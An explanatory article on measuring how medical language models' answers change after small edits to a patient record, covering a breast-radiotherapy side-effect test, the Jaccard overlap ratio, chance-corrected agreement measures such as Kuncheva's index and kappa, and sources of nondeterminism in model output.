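# Testing medical language models by making small changes to the patient record

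## What the test measures and why records vary

A large language model is a program that continues text with the words likely to come next. With enough training, it can respond to a question or a document with an answer, a summary or a letter. Hospitals already use such models to take notes during consultations and to draft discharge instructions, so the models work with patient records. Two clinicians who accurately write up the same patient will produce different records, and a useful model should handle either one. Researchers test for this by running a model on a record, running it again after one small edit to the record, and measuring how similar the two answers are.

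### The task: listing side effects of radiotherapy

Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, built a test of this kind around a routine job for oncologists, listing the possible side effects of radiotherapy. Before treatment, a patient signs a consent form that contains such a list. Afterwards her family doctor needs much the same list to know what to watch for, and many doctors outside oncology know little about radiotherapy.

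In the test, the model receives a short patient profile laid out like an electronic health record, with fields for age, diagnoses, past cancer treatments, current medicines and the latest oncology visit. Its instructions are to list the short- and long-term side effects of the patient's radiation treatment, one per line, with no explanations. A complete answer includes early effects, such as fatigue and sore skin, and effects that may appear years later, such as lung scarring or a second cancer. For most of these patients, the full list has 20 to 30 entries.

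Each of the 21 patients has two profiles that differ only in how they describe radiotherapy. The base profile mentions "radiation" without further detail. The specified profile adds the type of radiotherapy or the area treated to the same line, for example "radiation (chest wall and nodes)", where "nodes" means the lymph nodes near the breast.

### How two accurate records come to differ

A health system could easily hold both profiles of the same woman, because the radiotherapy department knows exactly which area it treated, while a family doctor writing years later may note only that she had radiation.

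Records differ in wording as well as detail. Clinicians abbreviate heavily. *Diagnosis decoded*, an analysis of German hospital discharge summaries, found at least one abbreviation in 92.0% of the diagnosis sections. Some abbreviations are ambiguous even to other doctors. "CA" can mean carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or "circa". *No BLT*, an article on acronyms in American records, sets a real progress note beside its plain English equivalent, in which "PAD, CKD, HTN" becomes peripheral arterial disease, chronic kidney disease and hypertension. The facts are the same, but the model receives almost entirely different text.

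Order and tone vary too. One doctor might start with the patient's cancer, while another starts with the complaint that brought the patient in that morning. "Patient denies pain" and "she tells me she has no pain" mean the same thing, but the first is more formal.

Records also vary in how much text is copied from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one American health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of words were duplicates. A fact that appears once in one record may therefore appear in every daily note for two weeks in another.

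Text copied from an earlier note can become wrong as the patient's situation changes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) checked the copied passages in 173 intensive-care notes against test results, orders and medication logs, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note contained the phrase "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two imaging studies in the previous 24 hours. If one record contains an outdated statement like this and another has the correct information, a model may be right to give different answers for the two.

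### Why a small edit can change a long answer

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary based on the patient record and the text written so far, then picks one to add. The simplest rule, called greedy decoding, is to always pick the token with the highest score, which involves no randomness.

An edit to the record can slightly shift the scores of all the model's options, and the model's choice changes if the second-best option gains more on the best than the gap between their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is about to write the first side effect in a list, with "Skin" at 8.42 and "Fatigue" at 8.40. If an edit raises "Fatigue" by 0.03 and leaves "Skin" unchanged, the list will begin with "Fatigue" instead. If the gap were 3, the same edit would not change the first entry.

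After a flip, the two runs no longer share an input. One continues from a list that starts with skin trouble and the other from a list that starts with tiredness, and every later score depends on that beginning. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called such points forking tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and looked for them in GPT-3.5, a now-old OpenAI model. In their plainest example, the model has to name the British head of state. It names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024.

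*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the scores of a model's top two candidates for the next token at the point where two outputs diverge. The study ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 school mathematics problems in two number formats that round slightly differently, using identical prompts and greedy decoding. The outputs diverged on 59 problems. The median gap at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and the top two candidates were exactly tied in 30 of the 59 cases. On comparable problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9.

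Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested the same point in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* by making small changes to a model's internal state at chosen tokens and checking the next ten tokens. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two scores were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the top score was well ahead.

The effect of a small change can also take a while to appear in the text. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to the numbers that encode a prompt inside the model. Two runs that differed only in this way typically began with identical tokens, and the internal difference between them sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

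None of these three experiments edited a record. Rounding and internal nudges are useful because an experimenter can make them arbitrarily small, but a change of wording is a bigger disturbance than it looks. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same questions to small open models using twelve templates with the same meaning, and tracked the internal representations from layer to layer. The representations of equivalent prompts moved apart, whereas those of pictures of one class mostly draw together in an image classifier. In one Llama model the distance grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. That distance, multiplied by how steeply the output responds to it, sets an approximate ceiling on how much the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts. A high ceiling does not prove that the difference is large,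 but the models became less sensitive to wording when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which suggests that the distance contributes to that sensitivity.

Small changes can also flip predictions that were not near-ties. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers, models that output a single label. When only the arithmetic changed, labels flipped only when the top two classes were almost tied. But when padding changed the input by shifting the position number attached to each word, even fairly confident predictions flipped. Editing a patient record also changes the input, so it can probably flip fairly confident predictions too.

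Two outputs can differ in wording and still give the same answer. For example, two lists of the same side effects in a different order give a clinician the same information. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of their altered texts to the end of a simulated committee discussion. All 15 remained different in wording, and three ended in a different decision. They had chosen those cases because the text had already diverged, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often decisions change. The result still shows why a test should compare the clinical items in two outputs rather than their wording.

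### Three kinds of edit

Whether a changed answer counts as a fault depends on what the edit did to the facts.

A meaning-preserving edit changes wording, tone or format but leaves every clinical fact the same. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of "Administer 5 mg of amlodipine daily" (a blood-pressure drug) with "5" written as "five". *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) requires that inputs with the same meaning lead to consistent predictions. An ideal model would give the same clinical content for both versions, though not necessarily in the same sentences.

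It is hard to make sure that an edit preserves the meaning. Another of Alkaeed's pairs turns "recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" into "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy". Read strictly, "immediately" now describes when the physician makes the recommendation, not when the insulin should start. Alkaeed's automatic synonym-finder also replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, with "stethoscope". If a model answers differently after a swap like that, the edit itself is part of the reason.

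A detail-adding edit makes a fact already in the record more specific, for example by changing "radiation" to "radiation (chest wall and nodes)". How an ideal model should respond is less obvious here, because some side effects depend on the area treated. The clearest case is lymphoedema, a lasting swelling of the arm that occurs when lymph cannot drain. *Does Breast Surgery Type Alter Incidental Axillary Irradiation?* cites a study in which about 3% of patients developed it after radiation to the breast or chest wall alone, compared with 21.6% when treatment also included the lymph node areas around the collarbone. *Breast cancer related lymphedema and shoulder mobility following radiotherapy* also reports a significantly higher risk after radiation to the nodes. However, a later review of 1,369 patients, cited in the first article, found no significant difference.

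So a model that adds lymphoedema when the record shows that the nodes were treated has made a sensible change. Listing lymphoedema for both profiles is also acceptable, since a 3% risk is still worth naming. Items tied to the treated area may differ between the profiles, but fatigue has little to do with the exact area, so ideally a model would not drop it just because the record mentions "chest wall".

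A content-changing edit alters or adds a clinical finding. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied what happens when AI tools that write notes add an unconfirmed diagnosis to the record and another model reads it later. They had a model neutrally rephrase a passage from a real hospital record, then made a second version by adding a possible diagnosis, worded as unresolved, that appeared nowhere else in the record. Both versions contain the same rewording, so comparing them isolates the effect of the added diagnosis.

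After an edit of this kind, an unchanged answer may be wrong. If the edit adds a well-supported finding, the model should revise whatever depends on that finding and leave the rest alone. If the added material is a doubtful diagnosis, like the one Liu and colleagues inserted, the model may report it as an open possibility or point out that nothing else in the record supports it, but should not present it as an established fact.

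### Scoring one list, and comparing two

Checking whether a list of side effects is right requires an answer key. Suppose the key for an imaginary patient receiving breast radiotherapy has five items: fatigue, radiation dermatitis (inflamed skin), breast swelling, pneumonitis (inflamed lung) and rib fracture. The model lists four: fatigue, radiation dermatitis, breast swelling and bladder inflammation. The first three are correct, but bladder inflammation is a side effect of radiotherapy to the pelvis, not the breast.

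Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, here 3/4, or 75%. Recall is the share of the correct items that the model gave, here 3/5, or 60%. A model can score high on one and low on the other. If it wrote only "fatigue", it would have 100% precision and 20% recall, and a patient who relied on its list would learn nothing about her lungs. A model that listed every side effect in a textbook would have perfect recall, but the five relevant items would be hard to find among dozens of others.

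Both scores are only as good as the answer key, which takes a lot of expert work to make. Seah and colleagues drew theirs from consent forms at two academic medical centres, with a team that included more than seven breast radiation oncologists, and it covers only one treatment for one cancer. Even a careful key becomes outdated, because doctors keep identifying new side effects and dispute some of the old ones.

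The overlap ratio compares the model's two lists with each other, so nobody has to decide which side effects are correct. It is the number of items the lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. A hospital could compute the ratio for a treatment its own specialists disagree about, or for thousands of records that no specialist has time to read.

Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio does not distinguish clinically appropriate changes from spurious ones. This matters for their own edit, because a model that adds lymphoedema when the edit shows that the nodes were treated loses as much overlap as one that adds bladder inflammation.

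## How the overlap ratio works and why fixed lists inflate it

Call the two lists A and B. In symbols, the overlap ratio J is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where |A ∩ B| counts the shared items and |A ∪ B| the different items across both lists. J is 0 when the lists have nothing in common and 1 when they contain exactly the same items, in any order. Statisticians call it the Jaccard index, after Paul Jaccard, who published a comparison of the plants in parts of the Alps and the Jura in 1901.

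Suppose a model answers the base profile with fatigue, radiation dermatitis, breast swelling and rib fracture, and the specified profile with fatigue, radiation dermatitis, breast swelling and lymphoedema. The lists share three items and contain five distinct items in total, so J = 3/5 = 0.6.

### Reading a score

Three of the four items in the answer stayed the same, which is 75%, but the ratio is 0.6 because the bottom of the fraction counts both items in the swap, rib fracture and lymphoedema. The ratio is therefore not the percentage of the answer that stayed the same.

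When the lists are equally long, there is an exact conversion. If each list has k items and they share r, then together they contain 2k − r different items, so J = r/(2k − r). Rearranging gives the share of each list that also appears in the other:

r/k = 2J/(1 + J)

GPT-5.3 had an average overlap of 0.53 in the free-form test by Seah and colleagues, which converts to about 69% of items in common. The true average share is slightly lower because the conversion is not linear. Replacing one item in a list of 20 gives an overlap of 0.90 with the original list, replacing five gives 0.60, and replacing ten gives 0.33.

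The overlap ratio gives every item the same weight, so a model that drops pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, loses as much overlap as one that drops nipple pain. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection* (Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell, 2024) proposes an alternative for ranked lists that gives more weight to differences near the top than to those near the bottom. Side-effect lists usually have no ranking, so someone would first have to decide how much each effect matters.

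### How list length and wording lower the score

The overlap ratio of two lists cannot exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer. If a model gives 10 items for one record and 20 for the other, the ratio is at most 0.5, even if all 10 reappear among the 20.

This means that one score can describe quite different behaviour. Suppose that after the edit, a model lists the same ten side effects as before and adds ten more. J is 10/20 = 0.5. If a model instead lists 15 side effects each time, with 10 in common, the two lists contain 20 different items and J is again 0.5. But this model has dropped five side effects, so a patient might miss a warning. To tell the two cases apart, a study has to report how many items the model dropped and how many it added.

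Wording also affects J, because a text comparison counts "radiation dermatitis" and "skin inflammation from radiation" as different items. If two lists of 20 share 18 side effects and the model words all 18 identically, J is 18/22 = 0.82. If it words four of them differently in the second list, only 14 match, and J falls to 14/26 = 0.54 even though the clinical content is the same.

Seah and colleagues used a second language model to match synonyms when they scored precision and recall. For the overlap ratio, they describe only standardising bullets and capital letters before comparing the sets. Some of the difference they measured between base and specified profiles could therefore be a difference in wording. It is hard to guess how much, but the same model wrote both lists from nearly identical prompts, so it may often have reused its own phrases.

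Other researchers merge synonyms before they compare. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, studied whether a model changes its diagnosis when a simulated patient insists on a different one. They counted two diagnoses as the same if software linked both to one concept in the UMLS, a large catalogue of medical terms. For names the software could not link, they used a numerical similarity score. *Abnormal Head Movements in Neurological Conditions* (2026) compares what GPT and Claude extracted about patients' symptoms, and supplements the Jaccard index with a purpose-built table of how closely movement terms are related.

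Merging synonyms does not always raise a low overlap ratio by much. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026), the clinical features that models identified in cases of the same category had an average overlap of 0.002. Matching features by meaning instead of by exact text raised that to only 0.003, so differences in wording explained almost none of the disagreement. The simplest way to check how much wording matters in a given test is to calculate the overlap before and after merging synonyms and report both figures.

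### Why a fixed list raises the score

Seah and colleagues used free-form generation in half of their study and fixed-list selection in the other half. For fixed-list selection, they gave the models an alphabetical list of 31 possible side effects, from brachial plexopathy (damage to the nerves that serve the arm) to temporary hair loss, and told them to pick those that applied. In one version of the prompt, they asked for 20 to 30 of the 31.

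Two answers that each include most of a fixed list must share many entries. If a model picks 25 of the 31 entries for the first record, it leaves out six. When it picks 25 again for the second record, at most six can be new, so at least 19 must be repeats. In general, two answers with k entries each share at least 2k − 31 entries when k is 16 or more. For k = 25, the lowest possible overlap ratio is 19/31, or 0.61.

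Random picks overlap slightly more than that minimum. If a model picked 25 of the 31 entries at random for each record, every entry in the second answer would have a 25 in 31 chance of being in the first. On average the answers would share 25 × 25/31, or about 20.2 entries, which gives a chance overlap of 0.68. For picks of k items from a list of N, the chance overlap is approximately k/(2N − k). *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* derives a formula that gives the same values, on the slightly different assumption that each item is picked independently.

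| Length of list (N) | Items picked each time (k) | Fewest items shared | Lowest possible overlap | Overlap of random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 20 | 9 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 31 | 25 | 19 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 31 | 30 | 29 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The last row is a rough stand-in for free-form generation, assuming the model chooses among 500 possible side effects. An overlap of 0.5 there would be strong evidence that the two answers have something in common, but random picks of 20 items from a list of 31 would produce about the same overlap. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* makes the general point that no fixed value of the ratio means "no relationship". With 100 items, the ratio for random selections centres on 0.5 when each selection contains about two-thirds of the items.

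The test is nearly useless when each answer contains 30 items. Each answer then leaves out only one entry from the fixed list, so the overlap ratio is 1 if both answers leave out the same entry and 0.94 if they leave out different ones.

These minimums apply only if the model sticks to the list, and a prompt cannot guarantee that. When Seah and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to select 20 to 30 entries, it found 86% of the correct side effects with a precision of 22%. Most patients have at least 20 correct effects, so 86% is at least 17 items. Seventeen correct items among 31 different ones would give a precision of 55%. For precision to fall to 22%, the model must have repeated entries or written many that were not on the list.

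A fixed list also raises overlap by removing differences in wording, because the model copies the entries from the prompt. The pair above scored 0.54 because of four synonyms. If the model had copied the terms from a fixed list, the two lists would have scored 0.82, with no change in what it told the patient.

Some entries also suit nearly every patient. Almost anyone who has breast radiotherapy could have fatigue or sore skin, so a sensible model picks those entries whatever the rest of the record contains. Suppose the model always picks 15 such entries out of the 31 and picks its other 10 at random from the remaining 16. Two answers would then share about 21 items on average, for an overlap of 0.74, even though the model is guessing wherever the record might matter.

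At the extreme, a model that selects the whole list every time scores a perfect 1. So does a model that always returns the same 25 entries, whatever the record contains.

The agreement between answers picked from a fixed list is real, and a clinic may have good reason to prefer a tool that picks from an approved list. But the overlap score can fall only a little with such a list, so a high value is weak evidence that the model handled the edit well. Seah and colleagues wrote that overlap would be "artificially high" for answers picked from a fixed list, and reported it only for free-form generation. They also concluded that a fixed list makes models more robust, but their only evidence is the precision and recall scores, since they give no overlap for the fixed-list prompts.

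A fixed list can also inflate precision. If 25 of its 31 entries are correct for a patient, choosing entries at random gives an average precision of 25/31, or 81%.

### Correcting for chance overlap

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, in a task called feature selection. A researcher with hundreds of measurements per patient might use an algorithm to pick the 20 that best predict a disease, then run it again on a different sample of patients to see whether it picks the same ones. *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (Kuncheva, 2007) gives a correction for chance that applies directly to lists of side effects.

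Kuncheva started from the general form

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

where each term is a number of shared items. For two picks of k items from a list of N, the maximum is k. The expected number is k²/N, because each of the k items in the second pick has a k/N chance of being in the first. If the picks actually share r items, the index is

(r − k²/N) / (k − k²/N) = (rN − k²) / (k(N − k))

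Kuncheva's index is 1 when the selections are identical, close to 0 on average when they are random, and negative when they share fewer items than random selections would. Kuncheva tested it on ten random orderings of ten items. The average index stayed around zero regardless of how many items each selection contained, while the plain overlap ratio rose as the selections grew.

The correction can reverse the ranking given by the raw scores. Suppose a model picks 25 entries from the list of 31 for each of two records, and 22 are the same. J is 22/28, or 0.79. But random picks would share 20.2 entries on average, so the model exceeds chance by 1.8 entries out of a possible 4.8, and the index is 0.38. Now suppose the model writes 25 items freely for each record from a vocabulary of 500, and 11 are the same. J is 11/39, or 0.28, but random picks would share 1.25 items on average, and the index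 is 0.41. By this measure, the free-form answers are slightly more consistent than the fixed-list ones.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, tested 15 stability measures against five properties that they considered essential. The Jaccard index had all of them except correction for chance. For measures that do correct for chance, the paper adopted a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. The fixed-list example has an overlap of 0.79, but would count as poor after correction. The cut-offs are conventions, though, and 0.38 and 0.41 are practically the same result.

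The index also changes in large steps when the model picks most of the list. When it picks 25 of 31 items, each extra shared item raises the index by 0.21. When it picks 30 of 31, the index can only be 1, if both answers leave out the same item, or −0.03, if they leave out different ones. Chance correction cannot recover information that the task did not let the model give, so a fixed-list test needs either a much longer list or a request for far fewer items.

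One requirement of the index is that both lists have the same length, as *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) points out in its comparison of such measures. Nogueira and colleagues removed this restriction with a more general formula. For lists of 20 and 25 items that are drawn from the same 31 and have 18 in common, the plain overlap is 0.67 and their measure gives 0.27.

The harder requirement is a known N. A model that writes freely has no list of options, so somebody has to assume a number. For two free-form lists of 25 with 11 items in common, the index depends on that assumption as follows:

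| Assumed vocabulary (N) | Index |
|---|---|
| 50 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 0.44 |

When N, the number of items a model could list, is above a few hundred, its exact value hardly matters because chance overlap is close to zero. But the number of side effects a model might plausibly list for breast radiotherapy could well be under 100, and in that range the same two lists can look worse than random or moderately consistent, depending on N. For free text, it seems more honest to report the plain ratio alongside chance-corrected scores for a range of N than to pick one value. When the set of options is known, there is no reason not to report both the plain ratio and the corrected score, as *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) does for variables that an algorithm selected from patient records.

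### What "random" should mean

Kuncheva's correction assumes that every item is equally likely to be picked, but real answers favor some items heavily. The model that always picks the same 15 obvious entries and guesses the other 10 has an average index of about 0.22, even though it shows no consistency on the entries where the record might matter.

A better baseline gives popular items a higher chance of being chosen. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had language models choose the most important fifth of the sentences in 120 web documents. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 62.3% of their choices. That looks very high against the 20% expected from two random choices of a fifth if every sentence were equally likely. But the models tended to favour sentences in similar positions and of similar lengths. Replacing each model's choices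 with random sentences of about the same position and length raised the expected share to 42.0%, so those preferences alone could account for two-thirds of the raw agreement.

For side effects, one could draw random lists in which each item appears as often as the model names it across all patients. Fatigue would then be in almost every random list, so two answers would get no credit for both containing it. A simpler check is to compare the model's answers for different patients. If those overlap as much as the two answers for one patient, the score doesn't measure how the model handled the edit.

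A small mistake in the baseline can produce a false finding. In an early version of Nakayashiki and Watanabe's calculation, the random draws could pick the same sentence twice. This made the random sets smaller than the real ones, which lowered the expected overlap and made too much of the real overlap look meaningful. They caught the error because a method that should have had zero agreement with random choices scored well above zero. After the correction, every comparison with random choices came within 0.006 of zero.

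Chance overlap marks the low end of the scale, where a score is not evidence of real agreement between answers. A tester also needs a repeat-run baseline for the high end, measured as the overlap between a model's answers to the same unchanged record, because that overlap may be less than 1.

### Items that are nearly the same

The synonym problem has a parallel in feature selection. Two genes may be so closely correlated that it makes no difference which one an algorithm picks, but a simple comparison of names counts the swap as a disagreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) introduces measures that give credit for such swaps.

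The measure first counts the exact matches between the two lists. It then checks whether each leftover item, meaning one that appears in only one list, has a close enough partner among the other list's leftovers. Two items are close enough if their similarity is above a threshold that the researcher chooses; the paper used 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure adds the near matches to the exact ones, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible value minus that same expected number. The number expected by chance depends on which items resemble each other, so no simple formula gives it. A computer estimates it by drawing thousands of pairs of random lists of the same lengths and averaging their scores.

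The method also has to limit how much one item can add to the score. Suppose one answer lists "red skin", "sore skin", "itchy skin" and "burned skin", while the other has only "radiation dermatitis". If all four phrases count as close to the single term, an older measure that Bommert and Rahnenführer examined would give this pair a perfect score. Their own measure counts only one near match, so the three extra phrases lower the score.

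Bommert and Rahnenführer tried four ways of counting near matches between two selections. These ranged from a strict one-to-one pairing to a simple count, in which they set aside the items both selections share, count the remaining items on each side that have a near match on the other, and take the smaller number. The four methods gave almost identical results on all 16,384 possible pairs of selections from seven items and barely differed on four real data sets. Bommert and Rahnenführer therefore recommend the simple count, which was the fastest.

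The method would restore the four matches lost to synonyms in the two lists of 20. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a synonym. Genes have measured correlations, but side effects have only names, and similar names can mean different things. The 31-entry list contains both "permanent hair loss in treated area" and "temporary hair loss in the treated area", and most patients would care a great deal about the difference. It also contains both "breast pain" and "breast discomfort/sensitivity", which many doctors would treat as one complaint. A clinician would have to approve the merges, or at least check a sample of them. The method also needs a full list of possible items for its random draws, so it does not solve the problem of the unknown N in free text.

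### Yes-or-no answers

Many tests ask the model for a single decision, such as whether a patient needs to be seen today, and count how often the decision stays the same after an edit. Chance agreement inflates this count too. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 80% of the original records and 80% of the edited ones. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, both would be "yes" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both "no" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of the records.

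Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two independent labellers who use each label as often as the real ones did. If the model in the example kept its decision on 90% of records, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

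Kappa has the same form as Kuncheva's index. A list of side effects is a series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible entry. Nogueira and colleagues proved that a closely related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, equals their stability measure when each decision has only two options, and that their measure equals Kuncheva's when the lists have the same length. In the earlier fixed-list example, each answer includes 25 of the 31 entries, a "yes" rate of 81%. The two answers agree on 25 entries, the 22 that both include and the three that both leave out, which is also 81%. Chance agreement is 69%, so kappa is 0.38, the same value as before.

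The chance figure also depends on the number of options, so *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives each of its tests a separate baseline, such as one in four for a question with four choices and one in five for a question with five. Those baselines assume that a guessing model picks each option equally often. For a yes-or-no question, that assumption gives a baseline of 50%, but the chance figure is 68% for a model that says "yes" four times out of five.

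Similar levels of raw agreement can hide sizeable differences in kappa. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three language models judged whether short answers in English were correct. Pairs of judges agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of the answers, but kappa ranged from 0.773 to 0.897.

Kappa can mislead in the opposite direction when nearly all the answers are the same. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports two human raters who agreed on 84.0% of the outputs they both checked but had a kappa of only 0.38. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82 for the same ratings. These values imply chance agreement of about 74% for kappa and about 11% for AC1. Both are calculated correctly, but a reader who sees only one could easily reach the wrong conclusion, so it helps to have the raw agreement and the share of "yes"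 answers as well.

### Fixed choices in hospital discharge summaries

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) shows these effects together in real hospital notes. Murin had two versions of GPT-5.4, a small one and the full model, fill in a form from American discharge summaries. The form had 17 questions, such as whether the patient had cognitive impairment, each answered "yes", "no" or "not documented", and 47 tags for the reason for admission. Murin left the notes alone and changed the instructions, using three prompts that asked for the same information in different ways.

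For most of the 17 questions, the usual answer was "not documented", so raw agreement would have been high even between careless readers. Murin therefore used kappa and left out questions with very few "yes" answers, for which kappa is unreliable. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the full model.

Most of the remaining disagreement came from the form's answer options. Of 24,523 disagreements in the small model's answers, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The prompts rarely led the model to contradict itself about a patient, but they often changed whether it treated a missing fact as a denial. When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" into one answer, median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the full one. Murin points out that merging any two options can raise agreement mechanically.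 Part of any stability score therefore depends on how finely the list divides the answer options.

Much less overlap is expected by chance for the 47 tags than for the 31 side effects, although both are fixed lists. The prompts produced an average of only 1.5 to 1.8 tags per note. If every tag were equally likely, random picks of that size would have an overlap of about 0.02, compared with 0.68 for picks of 25 from 31. The overlap expected by chance is actually higher than 0.02 because some tags were much more common than others. For example, two of the prompts each put the tag "other" on more than a quarter of notes, so they would both use it on about 7% of notes by chance. Even so, the answers could still differ widely.

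With the same prompt, the small and full models chose a different main reason for admission on 46% to 48% of notes. With the full model, changing the prompt altered the main reason on about one note in eight. Murin measured agreement on the complete sets of tags with the Jaccard index and states that this figure is not corrected for chance. With so few tags per note, the correction would be small. The bigger concern is that each tag strongly affects the index. Two answers with the same main tag but different second tags have an overlap of only 1/3.

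## How much output varies when the record does not change

A model often produces different answers when it is given the same record twice. An overlap of 0.6 between the answers before and after an edit therefore means little until the tester knows how much the answers overlap when the record is unchanged.

### Sampling and hidden settings

Much of this variation is intentional. At each step, the software converts the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. The probability of a token with score z is

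p = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

In the earlier example, "Skin" scores 8.42 and "Fatigue" 8.40. If no other token has a realistic chance, the list begins with "Skin" in 50.5% of runs at a temperature of 1, so about half of all pairs of runs begin differently. If "Skin" scored 3 points higher than "Fatigue" instead, it would come first in 95% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 99.8% at 0.5.

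Many testers set the temperature to 0, so the model always chooses the most likely token (greedy decoding) instead of sampling at random. In theory, this gives the same answer every time.

Not every provider lets developers choose the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests to Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets temperature to anything but the default.

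People who use a chatbot through its website know even less about the settings. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots this way and could check only the model name on the screen, not the exact version, the temperature or the system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's question). A provider can change any of these between two runs without telling anyone.

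### Rounding at temperature 0

Even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same input, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A model performs a huge number of additions for every token, and their order affects rounding. That order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together, which changes with how busy the server is. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding behind one patient's answer, although none of their text gets into it. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different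 outputs, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batch size. They had a small Qwen model make 32,640 next-token predictions without batching, repeated the run unchanged, and then ran the same text in batches of 32. The repeat matched the first run exactly. Batching changed the top token in 62 cases (0.19%), and in all of them the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart.

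At a rate of 0.19% per token, about 43% of 300-token answers would differ in at least one token, assuming tokens differ independently. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, with a coarser number format, 53.8% of answers differed when the batch size changed from 1 to 32.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the effect of batch size depended on input length. Batch size made no difference to the gap between the top two scores when inputs were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted that gap in more than half of the predictions. A tester could therefore measure perfect repeatability on records of one length and lose it on slightly shorter ones.

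Hardware and batch size can also change the output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same prompts with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the rest of the answer changed as a result. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Using a number format with more digits removed nearly all of this variation.

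A hospital that runs its own open model can also fix the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this causes an average slowdown of about 34%.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses two definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is the agreement between outputs under the same conditions, and reproducibility is their agreement under different conditions that the tester specified in advance. A repeat-run baseline therefore measures repeatability. Overlap after an edit measures a kind of reproducibility in which the record is the condition that changes.

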